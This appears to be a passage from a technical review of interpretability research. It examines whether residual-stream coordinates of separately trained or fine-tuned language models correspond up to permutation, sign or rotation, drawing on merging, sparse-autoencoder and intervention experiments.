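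These experiments cover only simple multilayer networks and convolutional classifiers, so they don't establish that transformers merge in this way. Theus and colleagues also used the ordinary loss without rescaling the logits, which would penalize the merged model for any shrinking, although a transformer's normalization layers could undo much of it. Their learned transformations stayed close to those from weight matching, which looks for similar weights. Their zero barrier more likely comes from matching than from keeping the networks apart, but the barrier alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

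### Matching with signs

Matching the streams of RMSNorm models while keeping individual coordinates intact requires a signed permutation instead of a general rotation. Coordinate 17 of A may then correspond to coordinate 203 of B with its sign flipped, which makes the two perfectly anticorrelated. An assignment that maximizes ordinary correlation avoids this pair because its correlation is -1, the lowest possible score.

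Suppose A has two uncorrelated coordinates and B is a copy of A with both negated. Each coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner and 0 with the other coordinate. The total correlation is −2 for the correct pairing and 0 for the wrong one, so choosing the assignment with the highest total gives the wrong pairing, however much data is used.

Sweeney's remedy follows from writing out the squared distance. If C holds the correlations, and coordinate i of A is paired with coordinate π(i) of B under the sign sᵢ, then minimizing the distance means maximizing

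Σᵢ sᵢ C_{i,π(i)}.

For any pairing, the best sign for each matched pair is the sign of its correlation, which turns each term into |C_{i,π(i)}|. So we can run the usual assignment on absolute correlations and then take the signs from the matched entries of C. In the example, the correct pairing now scores 2.

Sweeney proved that with uncorrelated coordinates and enough data, if at least two signs flip, matching on signed correlation recovers only the coordinates whose signs did not flip, which is about half when signs are random. He tested this by applying known signed permutations to RMSNorm models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and trying to recover them from activations. Signed correlation recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the pairings, while absolute correlation recovered all the pairings and signs. For TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough for full recovery. This test is the easiest possible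 case because every coordinate has an exact partner.

Ignoring the signs can be worse than not matching at all, because averaging a weight w with its partner −w gives 0. Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to Llama-2-7B, trained the copy briefly on code, and merged it with the original. The barrier was 6.14 without matching, 7.69 with the correct permutation but no signs, and 0.00 with both.

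Signs matter in the same way when one moves a trained adapter, a small set of weight changes that adapts a model to a new task, between models. Sweeney trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it reached 94.5% accuracy. He then moved it to a relabeled copy of the model, which had an accuracy of 52.5% without the adapter. The copy's accuracy rose to 94.4% when he applied both the permutation and the signs, but with the permutation alone it was 52.3%, about the same as without the adapter.

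In another test, Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify news articles and restaurant or shop reviews, then averaged their weights. The averaged model classified 91.2% of the news articles correctly. After he relabeled one copy, plain averaging gave 27.0%, and aligning the copies with a fitted permutation before averaging gave 24.9%. Aligning them with a fitted signed permutation instead restored accuracy to 91.3%, and a general rotation, with the gains folded, restored it to 90.6%.

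In all these tests, Sweeney applied the relabeling himself. Separately trained networks needn't be related by a signed permutation, so the more informative test used two RMSNorm models with 10 million parameters each, which he trained on the same text from different seeds. The barrier between them was 1.68 without matching, 0.66 with a fitted permutation and 0.42 with a fitted signed permutation.

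Allowing sign flips gives the fit more freedom, so the total correlation between paired coordinates was bound to rise. A lower barrier wasn't guaranteed, because the fit used only activations, not the merged model's loss. The barrier's drop from 0.66 to 0.42 is therefore evidence that at least some of the fitted signs were meaningful. The models had only four layers and a stream of 256 coordinates, and they trained for only 1,000 steps, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

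## Whether separately trained transformers share residual coordinates

Sweeney trained two small models from different seeds and found that they merged better after a signed permutation of the residual stream, which suggests that their residual coordinates partly corresponded. Adam and separate gains for each coordinate both treat the stored axes differently from other directions. If this effect is strong enough, two training runs might end with the same coordinates, apart from order and sign.

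There is no reason to expect separately trained transformers to order their residual coordinates the same way, because neither random initialization nor Adam depends on the order. Whatever ends up on coordinate 17 in one run is just as likely to end up on coordinate 203 in another, so a test has to compare each coordinate in one model with every coordinate in the other. The two main sources on this question, by McCann and Sweeney, are single-author preprints, and their conclusions need independent confirmation.

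### One rotation repairs a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes the weights, and its decoder adds up the weighted directions. Researchers often interpret these directions as features. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with 6 layers and 512 residual coordinates. McCann then applied it to other copies of the model, using nine training runs with different random seeds.

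The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the average vector. Across seven places in the network, the mean score on other seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer on. After a single Procrustes rotation of the other seed's activations, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann found the same pattern in a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that he trained to check nested brackets.

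The failure without a rotation confirms that coordinates with the same index do not correspond across seeds. The recovery is weaker evidence that the seeds share features, because explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rotated vectors, not whether the same features are active on the same text. In the bracket model, even random Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 at the internal sites.

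McCann also ran a stricter test, comparing the features' activity on the same text. The rotation raised the average correlation between Pythia seeds from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the site. It therefore recovers a good part of what the seeds share, but many features still behave differently.

One of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed's activations and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. At the middle layers, at least 99% of the directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best cosines averaged over 0.9. If the seeds' activations differ by a random rotation, the learned directions should too, and the best cosine among about 4,000 random directions would be about 0.16. However, the autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and changed little during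 training, in which case the high cosines would not be evidence about the language models.

### Whether the rotation is random

McCann concludes that the rotation R between two seeds is uniformly random, which would mean that training leaves no trace of the stored axes. His main evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix. For any orthogonal matrix with d rows,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

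where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a uniformly random rotation, this sum is typically within about 1 of zero, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be close to √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99.

A random relabeling of the coordinates gives almost the same distance. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the coordinates that keep their index, and for a random permutation this count averages one, regardless of the number of coordinates. Suppose two networks have matching coordinates that are numbered differently, so that coordinate 1 of the first network corresponds to coordinate 2 of the second, coordinate 2 to coordinate 3, and so on, with the last corresponding to coordinate 1. The trace is then 0 and the distance is exactly 32.

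The second piece of evidence is the eigenvalues of R. Each eigenvalue of an orthogonal matrix is a complex number of length 1, so it corresponds to an angle. The angles of a random rotation are spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann compared the angles of R with those of simulated random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no difference.

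This rules out some alternatives, such as every coordinate keeping its index while half of them flip sign. The distance would again be 32, but all the angles would be 0 or 180 degrees. It does not rule out a relabeling of the coordinates. Shifting every index by one gives 512 evenly spaced angles. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, and the angles from each cycle are also evenly spaced. The resulting gap is around 0.01, similar to the 0.007 to 0.010 that McCann measured for individual pairs. With samples of this size, the test would reject only a gap above about 0.06.

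More generally, eigenvalues can't show whether a matrix maps the stored axes onto one another, because they don't depend on the basis. If R is a permutation and Q is a random rotation, QRQᵀ has the same eigenvalues as R but mixes all the coordinates. Distinguishing the two requires examining the individual entries. Sweeney's ratio of discrete content, for example, is the average size of the matched entries under the best one-to-one pairing of coordinates.

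| Matrix with 512 coordinates | Distance from identity | Eigenvalue angles | Discrete content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | about 32 | almost even | about 0.14 |
| Random signed permutation | about 32 | almost even | 1 |
| Half the signs flipped, no reordering | 32 | 0 or 180 degrees | 1 |
| McCann's R | 31.99 | almost even | at least 0.144 |

The last entry follows from another number in McCann's paper, the average distance of 29.6 between R and the nearest permutation matrix. This distance corresponds to an average matched entry of 1 − 29.6²/1,024 = 0.144, which is far below 1, so the seeds are not relabeled copies of each other. His conclusion is therefore right to a first approximation, although the two tests he relies on most could not have established it.

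McCann attributes the whole effect to the search for the best pairing, but 0.144 may still be slightly too high for a random rotation. Without sign flips, no pairing can score more than the average of the largest entry in each row, which is about 0.135 for a random rotation of this size. The figure therefore exceeds chance if he searched only over permutations, but is close to chance if he also allowed sign flips. Running the same search on simulated rotations would show whether the search explains the whole effect.

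The ratio can also be near chance when a few coordinates do match. If 2% of the coordinates had exact partners and the rest were randomly mixed, the ratio would rise by only about 0.017.

Procrustes alignment can also make the relation between two networks look more random than it is. The fitted rotation R must cover every direction, and it is mostly noise in directions where the activations hardly vary. For example, McCann compared two checkpoints from one run of the bracket model. At the input, R's distance from the identity was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation of 64 coordinates. Yet the autoencoder from one checkpoint scored at least 0.90 on the other without any rotation. The input vectors combine nine meaningful tokens with six position values, so they occupy at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, and most of R is arbitrary.

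### Rotating one network as a baseline

A more direct test is to rotate one network's activations and check whether its units still match the other network's as closely. *Soft Matching Distance* does this gradually by raising a random rotation Q to a power α, which turns the activations by a fraction α of each of Q's angles, from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. If the stored axes are arbitrary, the match should be equally close at every α.

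In image classifiers, the agreement appears between seeds, across architectures, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The elementwise nonlinearity makes separate runs more likely to develop similar neurons.

de Varda and colleagues applied the same test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They recorded activations on 627 sentences and paired each unit of one model with the most correlated unit of another, ignoring sign. They then measured the correlations of these pairs on sentences they had held out. The average was 0.27 in the stored basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

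They also followed pairs of Pythia models with different seeds through training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At initialization, the stored basis had an advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. The advantage grew to 0.014 by the end of training, mostly in the later part. One of the five sizes was 70 million parameters, which McCann studied, so even at that size the stored axes seem to have a slight common structure that his tests could not detect.

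The late growth is consistent with an influence that acts through training, such as Adam's. de Varda and colleagues suggest one way this could happen, which they have not tested. A residual coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons may inherit their response pattern, and those neurons can resemble neurons in another model because of the nonlinearity. They also found the advantage in Mamba models, which use no attention, so it does not require attention.

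According to de Varda and colleagues, Meenakshi Khosla's group found that the stored axes of vision networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. This could reflect the difference between hidden neurons and residual coordinates, or a difference between images and language. Testing both hidden neurons and residual coordinates in the same language models would distinguish between the two explanations.

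### A few coordinates that keep their partners

Sweeney looked for matching individual coordinates in public models from separate pretraining runs. He fitted maps between the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of a language model with 1,536 residual coordinates, using about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and tested the maps on other text. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average. Ridge regression, in the last row, can fit any linear map but penalizes large weights.

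| Map between the streams | R² on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Same index | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

R² can be negative here even when matched coordinates are positively correlated, because Sweeney standardized the coordinates and a relabeling does not shrink its predictions when the match is weak. If the average correlation between partners is r, then R² is about 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5. The signed permutation's R² of −0.722 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.14, compared with about 0.01 for coordinates with the same index. But searching for the best partners would also find some correlation in a randomly rotated copy, so 0.14 alone does not show that the axes match.

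Sweeney also compares a similar pair, Qwen2-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a descendant of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ratio of discrete content was 0.110, slightly above the 0.088 expected by chance. As with the Pythia seeds, the relation between the two streams is mostly a dense mixture.

Ridge regression also has an advantage over the rotation in this table because it can shrink uncertain predictions. This advantage is not a general rule. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) notes that rotations usually did better than unconstrained linear maps in earlier work on aligning separately trained models.

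Some coordinates did keep the same partner and sign when Sweeney matched them separately on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and programming tasks. He selected only these pairs and tested them by intervention. He pushed a coordinate in the first model by eight of its standard deviations, pushed its partner in the second model, and correlated the resulting changes in the logits. The last two columns of the table give the average correlations for pairs with a negative sign, with and without the sign flip.

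| Models | Coordinates | Stable pairs | Negative pairs | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 896 | 28 | 10 | 0.185 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 6 | 0.189 | −0.021 |
| TinyLlama, two training runs | 2,048 | 10 | 3 | 0.169 | −0.051 |

The stable pairs make up between 0.5% and 3.1% of the coordinates. For all 19 negative pairs, the fitted sign gave a higher correlation than the opposite sign. The interventions used text that was not used to select the pairs, except for the 1.5B models, where Sweeney required agreement on that text too. When he repeated the selection without that text, he found 17 pairs, including all 15 in the table.

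The contrast was clearer with smaller pushes. At two standard deviations, the ten negative pairs of the 0.5B models scored 0.132 with the sign and −0.112 without it. These values are expected to be nearly opposite, because reversing a small push roughly reverses its effect on the logits. These tests are the only evidence that the signs are meaningful, since about half the signs come out negative in any fit. Sweeney found the same share after shuffling the tokens to destroy any real correspondence.

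He also compared pushing only the partner coordinate with pushing along the direction that a fitted rotation assigns to the original coordinate, which can use all 896 coordinates. Over all 28 pairs of the 0.5B models, the average correlation was 0.179 for the partner alone and 0.193 for the fitted direction. In a random rotation, the largest entry of a row accounts for only about 1% of the row's squared length, so one coordinate should reproduce much less of the effect. This is good evidence that these few coordinate pairs lie near the stored axes in both models. The correlations are still low, so partners have related effects but don't play the same role.

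### Whether the stable coordinates are outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions are the obvious candidates for these stable partners. They are few, they lie along the axes, and Adam helps produce them. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained, outlier dimensions made up 1.6% to 4.7% of the coordinates, a similar share to Sweeney's stable pairs. But the two groups could still be different coordinates, and nobody seems to have checked whether they are the same.

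His method gives outliers no direct advantage from their size. He standardized each coordinate before matching, left out the first two tokens of every text, where massive activations are common, and removed the part of each coordinate that the length of the activation vector predicts. An outlier dimension could still be matched across the models if it responds to the same tokens in both. A simple check would be to rank all the coordinates by typical size in each model and see where the stable ones fall.

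The average advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured may also depend on the outlier dimensions. They excluded the first token because its very long vectors inflated their results, but they did not test whether the advantage remains without those dimensions.

Another of their results suggests that ordinary coordinates may be involved, as well as a few huge ones. They standardized every coordinate and trained linear readouts for properties such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words. In all 12 models, the readouts concentrated their weight on fewer coordinates in the stored basis than after random rotations. Standardizing removes the effect of size, but outlier dimensions could still be unusually informative. Repeating the test without them would show whether training also aligns ordinary coordinates, at least weakly, or whether separate runs share only a few special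 coordinates and otherwise have arbitrary axes.

### Models with a common starting point

Fine-tuned models differ from separately trained ones. When Sweeney compared a model's coordinates with those of a version that had been trained further, the best match for nearly every coordinate was the one with the same index.

| Original model | Further training | Coordinates that kept their index |
|---|---|---|
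| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | following instructions | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | following instructions | 100% |
| SmolLM2-360M | following instructions | 100% |
| TinyLlama v1.1 | mathematics and code | 100% |
| TinyLlama v1.1 | Chinese | 100% |

Random initialization determines which coordinate takes on which role, and two models fine-tuned from the same starting model both inherit that assignment. Further training could in principle exchange coordinates 17 and 203, but it would have to exchange their entries in every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The completed exchange would leave the loss unchanged, so no gradient favors it. Halfway through, both coordinates would hold the same mixture of the two old values, and later layers could no longer separate them, which would raise the loss. Sweeney presents the retention of coordinate order as an observation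 about ordinary fine-tuning, since no theorem prevents an optimizer from exchanging coordinates.

A coordinate can keep its index while its values change. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, the median correlation of matched coordinates was only 0.30. Index matches can still be used to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics version, and all its coordinates matched that model's at the same index. About 90% did so when it was compared with three other Qwen2.5 models, and 0.2% when it was compared with Qwen2-1.5B.

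Fitting a map between the coordinates of related models can make transfer worse. Sweeney moved a sparse autoencoder from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematics version of that model, where an autoencoder trained from scratch had a relative error of 0.33. The transferred autoencoder had an error of 0.67 with the indices unchanged, 0.94 with a fitted signed permutation, and 1.12 with a fitted rotation, which is worse than always predicting the average. Across Pythia seeds, however, a rotation made the autoencoder usable.

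Coordinates also persist during pretraining, though the evidence here is a single comparison at layer 3 of one Pythia-70m run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that R's distance from the identity was 16.8, which he describes as about half the value for separate seeds. By the trace formula, the diagonal entries of R therefore average 0.72, while those for separate seeds average about 0. Most coordinates thus stayed close to their original axes, even though the autoencoder from the early checkpoint failed on the later one without a rotation.

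Matching by activations can miss a correspondence that exists. Sweeney applied known random relabelings to the coordinates of copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned the copies separately for 1,500 steps, and tried to recover the relabelings from the final models. Direct matching recovered 60% of the coordinates on average. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and combining the results recovered 91%, but this method did slightly worse than direct matching on Llama-3.2-1B because errors at a few steps carried through to all later ones. Unrelated models have no shared starting point to check against, so failing to find matching coordinates is only weak evidence that none exist.
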